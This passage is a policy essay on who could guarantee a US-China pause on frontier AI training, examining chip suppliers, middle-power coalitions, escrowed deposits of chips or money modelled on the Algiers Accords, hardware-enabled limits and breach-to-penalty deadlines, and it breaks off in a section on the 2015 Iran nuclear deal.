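Ukraine inherited a large part of the Soviet nuclear arsenal in 1991 and agreed to give it up. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum in December 1994. People often describe it as a security guarantee, but the three governments made much narrower promises:

- They would respect Ukraine's independence, sovereignty and existing borders.
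- They would not threaten or use force against Ukraine, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter.
- They would not use economic coercion to make Ukraine serve their own interests.
- They would seek immediate action from the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of an aggression, or the object of a threat of aggression, "in which nuclear weapons are used".
- They would not use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with an exception for an attack by Ukraine in alliance with a nuclear power.
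- They would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

Nobody promised to defend Ukraine or punish a violator. The American negotiators had insisted on the English word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to fight.

Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States and Britain called for the consultations, but Russia's foreign minister declined to meet his Ukrainian counterpart. Russia also vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and in 2022 it invaded the rest of Ukraine. The United States and Britain responded with sanctions and later with large weapons deliveries, but the memorandum did not oblige them to do either.

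Budapest is therefore weak evidence that guarantors break their word. The United States and Britain had promised very little, and arguably did all of it. Russia had more than enough power to protect Ukraine, but its interest lay in breaking the agreement, and no other signatory had a duty to act if it did.

A similar danger could arise with AI if a guarantor had a large AI programme of its own. A country a year behind both rivals might welcome a pause as a chance to catch up, and might secretly help one of them cheat in exchange for technology. A guarantor should therefore accept the same limit on training runs, and the treaty should specify who acts if the guarantor breaks it.

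### What each candidate could withhold

Most of the possible guarantors are middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses the term for advanced economies other than the United States and China. It classes a jurisdiction as lacking a frontier developer if no local company had trained a model above the threshold in a Californian AI law by July 30, 2026. States without a frontier developer would give up little by supporting a pause, so their support is weak evidence of how much they would sacrifice to enforce one.

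| Candidate | Leverage over the United States | Leverage over China | Depends on | Would risk by acting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Netherlands | Sole source of the most advanced chipmaking machines | Older machines and repairs | American parts and defence, Chinese orders | Sales to China, or access to American parts |
| Japan | Chipmaking chemicals and equipment | The same, apart from items it already restricts | American defence, Chinese rare earths | Mineral supplies, or the alliance |
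| South Korea | Fast memory for AI chips | Memory, apart from items it already restricts | American defence, its own factories in China | Those factories, or the alliance |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the AI chips that American firms design | Some less advanced chips | American arms | Its security |
| Hosts of large data centres | American chips on their soil | Chinese workloads on their soil | American chips and export licences | Future chips and investment |
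| Switzerland or Singapore | Very little | Very little | Trade with both | Tariffs, and its standing as a neutral |
| Middle-power coalition | All its members' markets and supplies | The same | American AI and defence, Chinese minerals | Retaliation against each member |
| UN body | None that survives a veto | None that survives a veto | The consent of both | Its working relations with both |

### The countries that supply the chips

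In theory, the chip suppliers are the strongest candidates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes a supply chain that depends on a few companies. American firms, mostly Nvidia, design the great majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them in only a couple of plants. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that etch the smallest features. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips need.

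A threat to withhold something works only if the other side is still receiving it. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China, so the Netherlands could threaten to withhold only older machines and their maintenance. These suppliers could hurt the United States much more, because its companies depend on all of them for their next chips. But they would also risk more by doing so, since they rely on American protection and ASML builds the light source for its best machines in California.

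They also know what offending China costs. After South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, Beijing halted group tours to the country and closed most of the Chinese stores of Lotte, which had provided the land. The Netherlands could calculate its potential losses more easily, since China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reviewed its database of arms control agreements and concluded that the binding constraint is domestic politics, particularly whether anyone at home is willing to pay to keep the agreement. In the Dutch case, someone would have to explain to ASML's workers why they should bear losses over a dispute about a data centre in Guizhou.

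Taiwan has the most leverage but is the least suitable guarantor. China claims the island as its own territory and would not sign a treaty that gave Taipei a right to punish it, and Taipei would be unwise to cut off chips to the United States, its main supplier of arms. Taiwan could still host inspectors who count chips as they leave the factory.

Supply cuts are also slow to take effect. In the example agreement, a party with 100,000 chips finishes its forbidden run in 116 days even if it never receives another chip. The penalty limits what it can build in later years, which may matter little if the finished model has already changed the balance of power.

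The threat against China will also weaken with time. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that China had planned to build its own AI supply chain long before the American chip restrictions, and has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products, with foreign chips only filling the gaps. This may not matter much for a pause in 2027. *Agreements Have a Clock* examines a longer plan from the AI Futures Project, in which the two powers agree in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. A supplier that signed in 2029 would be promising to withhold something that China might no longer need by 2035.

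The suppliers may also want to use their leverage for something else. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why these countries should keep sending AI chips to the United States if Washington denies them its best AI and China does not. If they trade their chip supply for access to American models, they can't easily threaten to withhold it when someone breaches a pause agreed between other countries. MIRI itself wants to use the supply chain mostly against countries outside an agreement led by the United States and China, and the case for using it that way is much stronger.

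### Hosts and neutrals

States that host large data centres physically control the equipment inside them. A host could cut the power to the chips of a party that cheats within hours, which is faster than any trade penalty. But it can do this only to chips the party has chosen to keep there. If the leading power has 2 million chips and keeps 100,000 of them abroad, the host can reach only 5%, and a party that plans to cheat will first move its important work home. Hosts also need American export licences for their next chips. MIRI notes that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, and argues that those two could therefore bring the hosts into an agreement, but the same dependence makes it hard for a host to punish either of them.

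By contrast, both rivals would probably accept Switzerland or Singapore as a meeting place, an arbitrator or an employer of inspectors, but neither country can impose a loss that a great power would notice. Neutrality also offers little protection from economic pressure. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods in an ordinary trade dispute, and cut it to 15% after Swiss concessions. A Swiss government considering a penalty against an American AI company would have reason to fear another tariff.

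Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more optimistic about such states. He argues that when great powers cannot verify each other's AI, "technological swing states" such as Singapore, South Korea and India can certify systems, mediate, and translate between rival sets of rules. One strategy he describes is delay and hedging, in which a state avoids committing itself to keep its access to both sides. That is sensible for a go-between, but a guarantor has to make its future conduct predictable. Tran also thinks staying non-aligned is getting harder, because these countries are so closely tied to both powers through trade, technology and finance.

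Caballero-Anthony (2026), in *A World Rearmed*, likewise expects middle powers to contribute to arms control through quiet diplomacy and norm-building instead of grand treaties. That seems about right for Singapore or Switzerland. Either could do more if the rivals left a deposit with it before the pause began, since withholding a deposit takes much less power than imposing a loss.

### A UN body and the veto

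The United Nations has the widest membership of any candidate, and its decisions on sanctions bind every member. But the Security Council makes those decisions, and both rivals have a veto there. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only in votes on peaceful settlement. A cheat could therefore veto sanctions against itself, so q is 0 for any penalty that depends on such a vote.

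There is one known way to make the veto work in favour of sanctions. When the Council lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal, it provided that a complaint from a participant would bring them back after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and Russia and China refused to recognise the result. Washington and Beijing could in principle accept a similar clause covering themselves, but enforcement would still depend on other countries being willing to cut their trade with a great power that called the sanctions illegal.

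A UN agency could still inspect or publish findings without the Security Council, as long as both rivals agreed to let it in, but someone else would have to impose the penalty.

### The proposal for a middle-power coalition

A group of countries can impose larger losses than any one of them, and its members can share the retaliation. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a plan summary posted on LessWrong, proposes a binding agreement that such countries could start without the superpowers. The summary describes the alternative as a "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the winner of the race will respect its sovereignty.

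The coalition would join an inspection regime and press everyone else to join. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of their AI services. If a country continued dangerous research outside the regime, penalties would escalate from targeted sanctions to broad embargoes and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

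Each red line would have its own countermeasure, which all members would impose together. This is close to what a good guarantee needs, because a country can see in advance what penalty a given act will bring. But the coalition would aim to force the United States and China to accept terms, rather than to guarantee terms they had already accepted. It could become a guarantor later if they joined.

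The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) identifies Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, France, Italy and the Nordic countries as the most likely members, with Australia, Canada and Japan in important roles. The whole European Union plus Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia would easily meet the GDP threshold but has less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would therefore also need India, whose influence Capri regards as uncertain, or several other very populous countries.

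The most serious objection is that a superpower could break up the coalition by dealing with its members separately. The coalition escalates as a group, but Washington can offer one government a tariff exemption and threaten another's defence arrangements. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) points out that middle powers' plans all depend on compute, model weights and access to advanced systems, which the great powers control. Capri notes that most of his candidates rely on American technology companies to run their critical infrastructure.

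A coalition member can gain by leaving even without a bribe. Suppose a coalition has ten members, and each gains 6 if the pause survives and loses 4 to retaliation if it takes part in the penalty. If all ten take part, the pause is sure to survive and each member gets 2. If one drops out and escapes the retaliation, the pause still has a 90% chance of surviving, and the dropout gets 5.4 on average. To keep that member in, a penalty for leaving would have to exceed 3.4, plus the value of anything the superpower offers. If five of the ten leave and each member had contributed equally to L, the loss that the coalition can impose falls from 50 to 25, and the required chance of detection rises to 0.72, the same as for a guarantor that acts half the time.

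Members could agree on penalties for leaving, but those that remained would have to impose them while already under pressure. Governments might also stay if they came to believe that even the best outcome of a race would leave them powerless under an American or Chinese superintelligence. A country that believed this would be hard to buy off, but it isn't clear that any middle power's government believes it yet.

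Another weakness of export bans is that a single seller can undo everyone else's restraint. During the Cold War, the United States and its partners agreed through a body called CoCom to deny advanced military technology to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts how Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by selling the Soviets advanced milling machinery, after which Soviet submarines had quieter propellers and were harder for NATO to track. A coalition is more secure when one member controls something nobody else can supply, as the Netherlands does, but it then depends entirely on that member.

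A group's voting rules also affect whether it will act as guarantor. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of supporting a penalty, the penalty has a 35% chance of passing when all ten must agree and a 99% chance when seven are enough. The 99% is too high, because the members' decisions would not be independent if a superpower put pressure on all of them at once. In the European Union, foreign-policy sanctions need every member state's agreement, but tariffs need only a qualified majority. An EU guarantee of an AI agreement would therefore be more believable if it relied on tariffs rather than sanctions.

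The plan acknowledges that timing could defeat it. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is within reach, it may accept complete economic isolation for a chance of total victory. The plan includes the right of self-defence partly for that situation, but few people would believe a threat by middle powers to attack a nuclear-armed state, and carrying it out would be extremely dangerous.

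### Pressure from the rivals themselves

Each party to a pause meets Walter's first condition better than any outsider could, because a breach would harm that party. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would have one of the parties apply pressure. They argue that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. They propose the threat as a way to reach an agreement, but the same restrictions could also punish a breach.

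The political scientist William Norris gives three conditions for economic pressure to work, which the China Focus student essay *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) applies to the recent trade war. The state applying the pressure must need the trade less than its target does. The target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. And the demand must be small enough for the target to concede, since no economic pain will make a state give up an interest it regards as existential.

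The essay finds that American tariffs and export controls met none of these conditions. Intel, Qualcomm and other American chipmakers earned more in China than at home, and China controls roughly 70% of the world's rare earth supply. Tariffs cut China's share of direct American imports by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as companies bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan instead. Washington also appeared to demand that China accept American technological dominance indefinitely.

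Goldstein and Salib's proposal does better on the last condition, because a mutual pause would require much less of China than permanent inferiority. But it would be difficult to persuade Beijing that Washington wants a mutual pause. In his September 2026 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's hostile response. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, quotes experts who saw both sides of the American debate as attempts to contain China. A threat to throttle trade, made before any deal exists, would probably strengthen that view.

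Washington's own will to act is uncertain. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, *A Strategy of Extraction*, 2026). Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of that year the administration was holding back new export controls, even in response to Chinese cyberespionage, to protect a trade truce. The new chip restrictions of November 2026 are evidence of a stronger will. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2, says American policy could move toward either a transactional approach to China or strict enforcement, and expects something in the middle. Beijing could reasonably conclude that q is well below 1 and that it can lower q further by offering economic concessions.

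Smaller threats are easier to believe. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) estimates that a complete break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. A president might hesitate to make that break over one data centre, but could plausibly suspend one class of exports for six months.

China could do the same in return, which would strengthen the guarantee because Beijing would punish Washington and the chip suppliers would hardly dare to. According to Inside Retail's *Inside China’s expanding economic toolkit targeting the US*, since October 2025 China has tightened its licensing of rare earths and passed laws to punish foreign entities that move supply chains out of the country. It has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, which reduces what Washington can threaten to withhold. If the treaty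 listed in advance what each side could suspend after a breach, each would face a penalty from a rival with a strong reason to impose it.

The obvious defect is that each party would judge its own case. Either might allege a breach to win an unrelated trade dispute, and the other would retaliate for a penalty it thought unjustified. The rivals could agree that neither may suspend trade until an outside arbitrator has confirmed the breach. Switzerland or Singapore could provide the arbitrator because the country would only have to issue a finding, although even that would make one of the rivals its enemy for a while.

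Other countries could make the penalty stronger by promising not to undercut it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a more drastic promise, in which signatories agree not to obstruct another party's reasonable "Protective Actions", which range up to limited military strikes and would be reviewed for abuse. For an AI pause, third countries could simply promise not to replace the suspended goods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that a US-China agreement could bring in each side's allies, and those allies are often the alternative suppliers. Japan and the Netherlands might well agree not to replace American exports to China, but Australia, which mines rare earths, would find it much harder to refuse them to the United States after an American breach.

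## Placing computing power or money with a third party

It is hard for a small country to refuse to sell something to a great power, but much easier to refuse to give back something it already holds. Escrow makes use of this difference. An independent third party holds assets for two or more others and hands them over only when someone has met agreed conditions. For example, a house buyer leaves a deposit with a lawyer until the seller hands over the keys.

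In an AI agreement, each rival would place something valuable with a third party before the pause began. A rival that complied would get its asset back, and one that cheated would lose it. The holder would not need to be strong enough to hurt either rival, because it could punish cheating by keeping the asset. Its military strength would matter only if an owner tried to take the asset back by force. A great power could still press the holder with tariffs or threats, so the holder would need some courage.

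### How Algeria helped to free the American hostages

In November 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran, and ten days later President Carter froze Iran's assets in American banks. In January 1981 Iran still held 52 Americans. Neither government would go first in exchanging the money for the hostages, because the other might not follow through.

Both governments asked Algeria to act as intermediary. The resulting deal, known as the Algiers Accords, took the form of an Algerian statement of what each side had promised. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), dated January 19, set out this sequence:

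1. The United States would move Iranian gold, deposits and securities to a central bank acceptable to both sides, in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. They chose the Bank of England.
2. Algeria would certify that the 52 Americans had safely left Iran.
3. Algeria's central bank would then tell the Bank of England to pay out.

Until Algeria certified the departure, either side could withdraw on 72 hours' notice. The assets would go back to the United States if Iran withdrew, or if the United States withdrew and the hostages were still in Iran when the 72 hours ran out. But if the hostages left during an American notice period, the payment would go ahead, so Washington could not avoid paying by giving notice just before they left.

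The assets reached the London account on January 20, and the hostages left Iran the same day. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the accords created, described in its *Interlocutory Award* (1986) how the Bank of England divided the $7.955 billion. The bank sent $3.667 billion to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans from groups of banks with American members. It kept $1.418 billion to cover other debts to American banks and disputed sums. The rest, about $2.87 billion, went to Iran's central bank.

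Escrow suited this exchange because the condition was a single event that Algeria could easily confirm. Once the hostages had left, Iran could not secretly undo their release, and within a day each side had what it most wanted. The deposit was also easy to make, because the money was Iranian and Washington had already frozen it. A deposit under an AI agreement would have to come from assets its owner was free to use.

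A twelve-month pause, by contrast, requires each party to comply every day, and nobody can observe that a government is not training a model as directly as Algeria could observe 52 people leaving. The same declaration contained one continuing promise, an American pledge not to intervene in Iran's internal affairs. Nobody held money as security for it, and Iran later accused the United States of breaking it.

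### The account that Iran stopped topping up

The accords also included a longer-lasting deposit. American companies and citizens had many claims against Iran, and the United States agreed to end their lawsuits in American courts and send the claims to arbitration. The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) created a tribunal in The Hague to decide them. Iran and the United States each appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three. Winners could enforce an award against either government in the courts of any country.

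A Security Account ensured there would be money to pay awards against Iran. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how, in August 1981, the United States transferred another $2.038 billion of Iranian assets to a Dutch bank. The bank put $1 billion in the account and sent the rest to Iran. Iran had to top up the account whenever the balance fell below $500 million, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award. Interest went into a separate account, which Iran could use for the top-ups. An agreement published on Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's website, gave the Dutch banks legal immunity for this work, which the holder of an AI deposit would also want.

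Iran topped up the account for many years but stopped after several large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million on November 5, 1992. It argued that the remaining money would cover the remaining claims. The United States complained to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal in 1993. In December 2000, the tribunal found that Iran had been in breach for eight years but declined to order it to pay, saying that it expected Iran to comply in future. The tribunal also refused an American request to pay awards owed to Iran into the account until the balance recovered.

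Money already in the account paid the winners regardless of what Iran thought of the awards, but Iran's promise to add more depended on its goodwill. The parties to an AI agreement should therefore deposit the full amount before the pause begins. If they want the deposit to shrink over time, they should write that into the agreement. The tribunal noted that Iran and the United States could have included such a term but did not.

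They had also left out what would happen to any surplus. The $3.667 billion for bank loans was more than needed, and the leftover money had grown with interest to about $485 million by March 1986. Iran wanted it back, while the United States said the two governments would have to negotiate. The tribunal sided with Iran that August and ordered the return of most of the money the following May, more than six years after the hostages went home. An AI agreement should state where every dollar or chip goes in each outcome, including a partial breach and a collapse in which neither side is clearly at fault.

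The tribunal still exists. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A 34*, it has resolved all the private claims but not all the cases between the two governments. *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip* (2026), by the American law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, reports that Iran's pending multibillion-dollar claims date from 1981 and that the tribunal heard arguments in the largest case in 2019. A court this slow can eventually compensate a wronged party, but it would be no help five months into a twelve-month pause.

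### Chips in a country their owner does not control

For AI, Patell and Guest suggest depositing computing power. The United States would house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it had little control, and would keep using them remotely to train and run models. If it broke a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The same arrangement could back a promise to pause training.

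Chips have an advantage over most deposits because their owner can still use them while someone else holds them. Hosted chips can keep running the AI models that answer customers' questions, whereas Iran could not use the uranium it shipped abroad under the 2015 nuclear deal.

Chips may also keep their value as security better than money. If AI turned out to be far more powerful than the parties had expected, a cash deposit might seem trivial, while a chip would probably be worth more, at least until factories caught up with demand. Losing chips would also directly reduce what a party could gain by cheating, because a newly trained model is of little use without machines to run it. A party that kept half its chips abroad would lose half its computing capacity if it were caught cheating.

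Harack and colleagues suggest that a party could also run ordinary AI work in the neutral data centres they propose for checking declared computing. It would lose that compute if it left the agreement. They suggest that states move their chips gradually and in lockstep to build confidence. If each rival moved 2% of its chips a month (an invented rate), both would have 24% abroad after a year, and neither would be much more exposed than the other at any point.

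Placing computing power with a third party would be a stronger guarantee than relying on the chips a company rents overseas, which it could abandon before cheating. The agreement would fix the number of chips, inspectors would count them, and removing any would be a breach.

Secrecy is the main practical problem. A company that runs its best model in a foreign data centre risks having a copy stolen. Harack and colleagues expect that both sides might want the right to wipe or destroy the machines' memory if someone attacked the site. They think construction could start immediately but acknowledge that some security problems have no publicly known robust solution. A cautious owner would send only its less sensitive work abroad, so losing the site would do it less harm.

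China would have a further difficulty because many of the best chips are American and Washington controls their export. It would need Washington's permission to deposit Nvidia chips. Beijing could deposit Chinese chips or gold instead, though it would want a holder beyond the reach of Western governments, which froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022. If it chose gold, the parties would have to agree on how much gold a chip was worth.

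### How large the deposit has to be

The compliance condition gives a minimum size. If a cheat loses a deposit E as well as the existing penalty L, complying pays when

p ≥ (g − c)/(g + L + E)

Solving for E gives

E ≥ (g − c)/p − g − L

Suppose c = 10 and L = 50, as in the earlier invented example, and inspectors catch half of all cheats in time. The deposit must then be at least 90/0.5 − 100 − 50 = 30 if cheating is worth 100, and at least 990/0.5 − 1,000 − 50 = 930 if cheating is worth 1,000.

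| Chance of catching a cheat in time (p) | Deposit needed if g = 100 | Deposit needed if g = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 210 | 2,910 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 930 |
| 0.80 | None | 188 |
| 0.90 | None | 50 |

Suppose each unit is worth $1 billion and a chip costs $30,000 (both figures are invented). A deposit of 30 units is then a million chips, which would be painful but conceivable for a country that has 2 million. A deposit of 930 units is 31 million chips, far more than such a country has. Better inspection greatly reduces the deposit needed and is probably easier to negotiate than a larger deposit.

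These figures assume that a state caught cheating loses what it gained. If it instead keeps its advantage and loses only the penalty and deposit, then E must be at least (g − c)/p − L. At p = 0.5, the deposit rises from 30 to 130 in the first case and from 930 to 1,930 in the second. The model in Patell and Guest's appendix is closer to this harsher version, because a state that achieves dominance keeps it whatever happens to its deposit. Patell and Guest find that the deposit must be at least as large as everything an aggressive government expects to gain.

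Their difficulty in setting the amount comes from the power shift problem, because a deposit that is large enough today may not stay so. They suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Increasing the deposit relies on later payments, which was the weakness of Iran's account. A government that expected to dominate the world would probably not hold back to avoid losing artifacts.

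A large deposit also does more harm if an honest party loses it by mistake. If the party has a probability f of losing its deposit this way, complying is worth c − f(c + L + E). With a deposit of 30, the party is better off than with no deal only if f is below 11%. With a deposit of 930, f has to be below about 1%. No sensible government would risk that much on an inspector's first report, so the agreement would need an arbitrator who makes very few errors.

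### Getting the deposit back

Patell and Guest's other two difficulties concern what happens to the deposit after the owner hands it over. An owner that knows when it will get the deposit back can wait until then and break its promise afterwards. In the example agreement, returning the deposit on the last day would not ease the trailing power's fear of what happens after the agreement ends. Hosted chips ease the problem because they can stay abroad indefinitely while their owner uses them. Alternatively, the holder could keep the deposit for a set period after AI reached an agreed level of ability. Patell and Guest argue that even a limited period would give rivals time to negotiate or catch up.

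The other difficulty is that a state with very powerful AI might use it to take the deposit back by force. The holder could destroy the assets as soon as it noticed the breach, so the attacker would have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time.

The owner seems more likely to quietly persuade the holder to do nothing. This would work if the deposit were returned automatically unless the holder intervened. It would be safer for the holder to keep the deposit until an inspector certified compliance, as the Bank of England kept the money until Algeria certified that the hostages had left. An owner that cheated would then need a false certificate to get its deposit back, which is harder to excuse than a delay. Because a rival could try to hold up an honest owner's certificate, the agreement should let the arbitrator issue one instead.

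It also matters who gets a forfeited deposit. A host that could keep a million chips would have a strong reason to find a breach, and so would a rival that stood to receive them. Destroying the chips would be wasteful but would give nobody a reason to lie. Giving them to the wronged rival might help it catch up, which could be worth the risk of a false accusation if neither that rival nor the host had any say in the ruling.

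### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

Hardware could impose a penalty without anyone having to decide on it. Patell and Guest discuss "automatic degradation", in which a breach locks or destroys the offender's assets. Their toy example is a kill switch on the power supply of important military data centres, triggered by evidence of an American first strike. They describe it as an escrow in which the mechanism is the third party. Rivals would have a strong incentive to fake the evidence, and if the switch had no override, a false alarm could be disastrous.

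*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a design that could prevent some breaches instead of punishing them. Each device would contain an AI chip and a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could prove what the chip had done and enforce agreed limits on its use. In the paper's example agreement, the chips could stop any training run that reached 10²⁷ operations. A party that wanted to cheat would have to break into the devices or find chips that were not in them.

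Both rivals would need to trust the guarantee processor, and each would suspect the other of hiding a back door in it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two sides could design it together and justify every choice to each other. Or each device could contain two of these processors, one from each side, and lock itself if their outputs differed. The two sides might also build tamper-resistant enclosures for each other's chips. But Aarne and Petrie would not let one side build the other's guarantee processor, because the builder could use a hidden flaw to restrict its rival's chips.

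Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, inspectors test one device in every thousand. If a factory slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A forbidden run in the example agreement needs about 32,000 chips working all year, so the sample would almost certainly include some of them, though the test would still have to detect the flaw. Theft of a powerful model is a harder problem, because one compromised device might be enough.

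None of this would be ready for a pause in 2027. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology might need "several years" to develop, and the parties would still have to account for the older chips that lack it. Money could be in place much sooner. The first Algiers escrow was fully funded a day after the declaration, although the Dutch account took another seven months to arrange.

A longer agreement would also have to settle who can change the rules inside the chips, since a limit on operations goes out of date as algorithms improve. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring a group of approvers, or a supermajority of states, to agree to each update, with a basic set of rules to fall back on. If Washington and Beijing each had a veto, neither could loosen the limit alone, but either could prolong the pause by refusing to lift it, unless the chips already contained an end date. An outsider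 with a casting vote could break the deadlock, but it would then have power over nearly every advanced chip in both countries. Each rival would therefore have much more reason to bribe, hack or threaten it than to do so to a bank holding a deposit.

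## Setting deadlines for breach, penalty and the end of the pause

A deposit deters cheating only if the holder can confiscate it before the cheat gets what it wanted. In the example agreement, 100,000 chips finish a forbidden training run in 116 days. If the cheat needs another four days (an invented figure) to copy the model to places that inspectors don't know about, its breakout time is 120 days. After that, nobody can be confident that the violation has been undone. *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of MIRI, calls the verifiable deletion of a model an unsolved problem. Ordinary training leaves many copies on different chips, and the best openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

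The guarantor therefore has to meet a deadline:

time to detect + time to judge + time for the penalty to bite < breakout time

Suppose, again with invented figures, that inspectors take 30 days to notice the run, arbitrators take 45 days to rule on it, and a trade penalty takes 90 days to hurt. The penalty would then hurt after 165 days, which is 45 days too late. Daley makes a similar point about monitoring: catching a run after someone has trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

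### Which stage to shorten

| Arrangement | Detect | Judge | Penalise | Total days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 30 | 45 | 90 | 165 |
| Instant detection | 0 | 45 | 90 | 135 |
| Instant judgment | 30 | 0 | 90 | 120 |
| Deposit forfeited in 5 days | 30 | 45 | 5 | 80 |
| Deposit, with a 15-day judgment | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |

A faster penalty is the only single change that would make the original arrangement quick enough. Perfect inspection would still leave it too slow, and an instant ruling would only cut its response time to equal the breakout time. A trade penalty is slow because the offender has stocks to run down, whereas the holder of a deposit can act as soon as it is told to keep the deposit.

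Judgment is the cheapest stage to shorten, since it takes very little money and no new technology. The parties can appoint the arbitrators when they sign, agree what counts as evidence, and set a deadline for the arbitrators to rule on whatever they have. Detection is the most expensive stage to shorten because it requires more equipment. It also requires deeper access, and inspectors who have to decide sooner will probably raise more false alarms.

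Detection will not always take exactly 30 days. If inspectors have the same chance of noticing the run every day and take 30 days on average, the chance that they notice it within T days is

p = 1 − e^(−T/30)

In the earlier example with a gain of 100 from cheating, compliance required p to be at least 0.60, and p takes about 27 days to reach that level. That leaves roughly 92 days for the judgment and the penalty. If the gain is 1,000, p has to be 0.94, which takes 86 days to reach and leaves 34. The arrangement in the last row of the table needs 20 days after detection, so it would fit in the time left in both cases.

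The deadline also depends on how many chips a cheating party can use together. A million chips would finish the forbidden run in under 12 days, and no arbitrator is likely to work that fast. The parties would then have to slow breakout, for example by keeping chips switched off or allowing only slow connections between groups of them.

Another option is to require the accused party to switch off the suspect chips when inspectors raise an alarm, and to keep them off until the arbitrators rule. At an invented price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for 45 days costs $216 million. That is a tolerable price for a false alarm when the alternative is to risk a $30 billion deposit. Refusing to switch the chips off can itself be a breach, which arbitrators could confirm in a day.

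Open defection needs no detecting or judging, so even the 90-day trade penalty would bite before day 120.

### Iran's nuclear deal on paper

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is the fullest precedent for such deadlines. Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Negotiators thought in terms of breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. American officials estimated that the deal would lengthen breakout time from two or three months to about a year.

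Iran contributed to this by shipping more than 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removing about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA could inspect the enrichment plants every day. It was an inspector rather than a guarantor, and only the governments could impose penalties.

The text of the deal, on the website of the German Federal Foreign Office, sets out what would happen after a complaint:

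| Stage | Time limit | Extension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint Commission, made up of the parties | 15 days | By consensus |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both at once | 15 days | By consensus, for the ministers |
| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 days | None |
| UN Security Council | 30 days | None |

The whole procedure took 65 days if nobody extended it. With a breakout time of a year, that left 300 days for inspectors to notice a violation and for sanctions to start hurting, so on paper the deal comfortably met the deadline.

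The last stage is snapback, in which the old UN sanctions return unless the Council votes to keep them lifted. To stop Iran's friends from stalling, the draft Council resolution gave a member ten days to call that vote, according to RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*. The returning sanctions would not apply retroactively to contracts companies had already signed.

### What outsiders could not do after 2018

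President Trump took the United States out of the deal on May 8, 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. One of his complaints was that the limits would expire.

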